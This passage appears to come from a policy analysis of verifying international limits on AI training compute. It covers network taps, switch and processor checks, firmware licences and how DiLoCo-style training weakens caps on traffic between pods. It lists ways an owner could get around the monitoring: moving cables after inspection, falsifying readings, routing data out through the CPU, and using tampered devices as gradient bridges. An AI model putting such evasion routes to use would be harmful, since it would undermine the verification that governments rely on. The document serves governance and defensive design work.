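Inspectors would need the switch maker's help to monitor data moving inside a rack. Nvidia's racks use copper cables for NVLink, and inspectors can't split the signal in a copper cable as they can split light. Cankaya suggests copying sampled data inside the NVSwitch chip, which only Nvidia could arrange, and expects this to take at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. The alternative is to put a signal-boosting chip in each cable, which would add a delay of about 60 nanoseconds each time data passed through one.

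Splitters also weaken the live signal. Cankaya expects that diverting even 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large data centre, and a single faulty transceiver can slow a whole training run. So owners have practical as well as commercial reasons to resist taps. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could still verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

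### Lead times, old switches and unrestricted makers

New hardware takes years to develop and deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop limits inside AI chips, and another 4 years before enough of those chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Broadcom would probably have to wait until Tomahawk 8 to add new circuits.

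Some versions of the Fixed Set proposal need no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cabling processors into small pods with slow links between them. Inspectors could then check the cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors with a couple of weeks' work. These measures suit an owner who wants to prove its good behaviour, but are much weaker against one prepared to move cables after an inspection or falsify the readings.

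Data centres also have many fast switches without such limits that could keep working for years. One option is to change the processors' firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing AI chips with certain common security features could support a related mechanism, an expiring licence, within a year. But that design is for processors, and an owner could decline to install the update. A stronger option is to make new processors block full-speed connections to old switches. The old switches would then be useful only with old processors, which lose value quickly as faster ones come out.

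The same check in the processor would deal with most attempts to substitute another maker's switch, because any unapproved switch would get only a slow link. The owner might still send data from the processor to the server's CPU and out through an ordinary network card. O'Gara and colleagues suggest discouraging this by adding a delay to the processor's connection with the CPU, though the delay could also slow legitimate work.

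Putting the check in the processor makes Nvidia far more important to the scheme than any maker of Ethernet switches. Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco would mostly have to make switches that an approved processor could recognise. The check would not restrict Google's or Huawei's processors unless those companies added it too. A Chinese buyer might well choose an unrestricted Huawei system over a restricted Nvidia pod, even if each Huawei processor were slower.

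### Training with less communication

A Fixed Set works only while large training runs need a lot of traffic between pods. Engineers are reducing that traffic with methods like DiLoCo, in which each group of processors trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes, instead of combining gradients at every step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo by training Llama 3.1 8B on their two servers, which combined their changes every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, thousands of times the average for text answers.

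The experiment was very small, but a calculation for a larger model gives a similar result. The 671-billion-parameter example would exchange 1.34 terabytes every 500 steps, which at ten seconds per step averages about 270 megabytes per second. That is about 190 times what a pod needs to answer users' questions, so a limit close to that lower rate would still slow training enormously, while a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would hardly slow it. The method that BIS asked about in 2023 may therefore already be too loose, and a strict limit would have to remain effective as training methods improve.

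Those improvements are coming. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable". O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could also tamper with a few devices and use them as bridges to carry combined gradients between pods, which would be much cheaper than altering every processor.

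Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests making it harder for pods to reach each other. Each pod would accept requests only through a device that distributes them at random, so one pod couldn't address a message to another. This would interfere with training across pods without slowing answers to users, provided the owner couldn't add another route.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, may be harder to limit. Most of the work is generating answers, which pods can do separately while exchanging little more than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning. The pods do need updated copies of the model, and each copy of a 671-billion-parameter model is 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A strict limit would block those copies, but it would also stop ordinary owners from installing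 new models, so any workable rule needs an exception for loading models. If the exception allowed a new copy every day, reinforcement learning could continue with daily updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending each model through a server that the inspector trusts, which would check it before passing it to the pods.
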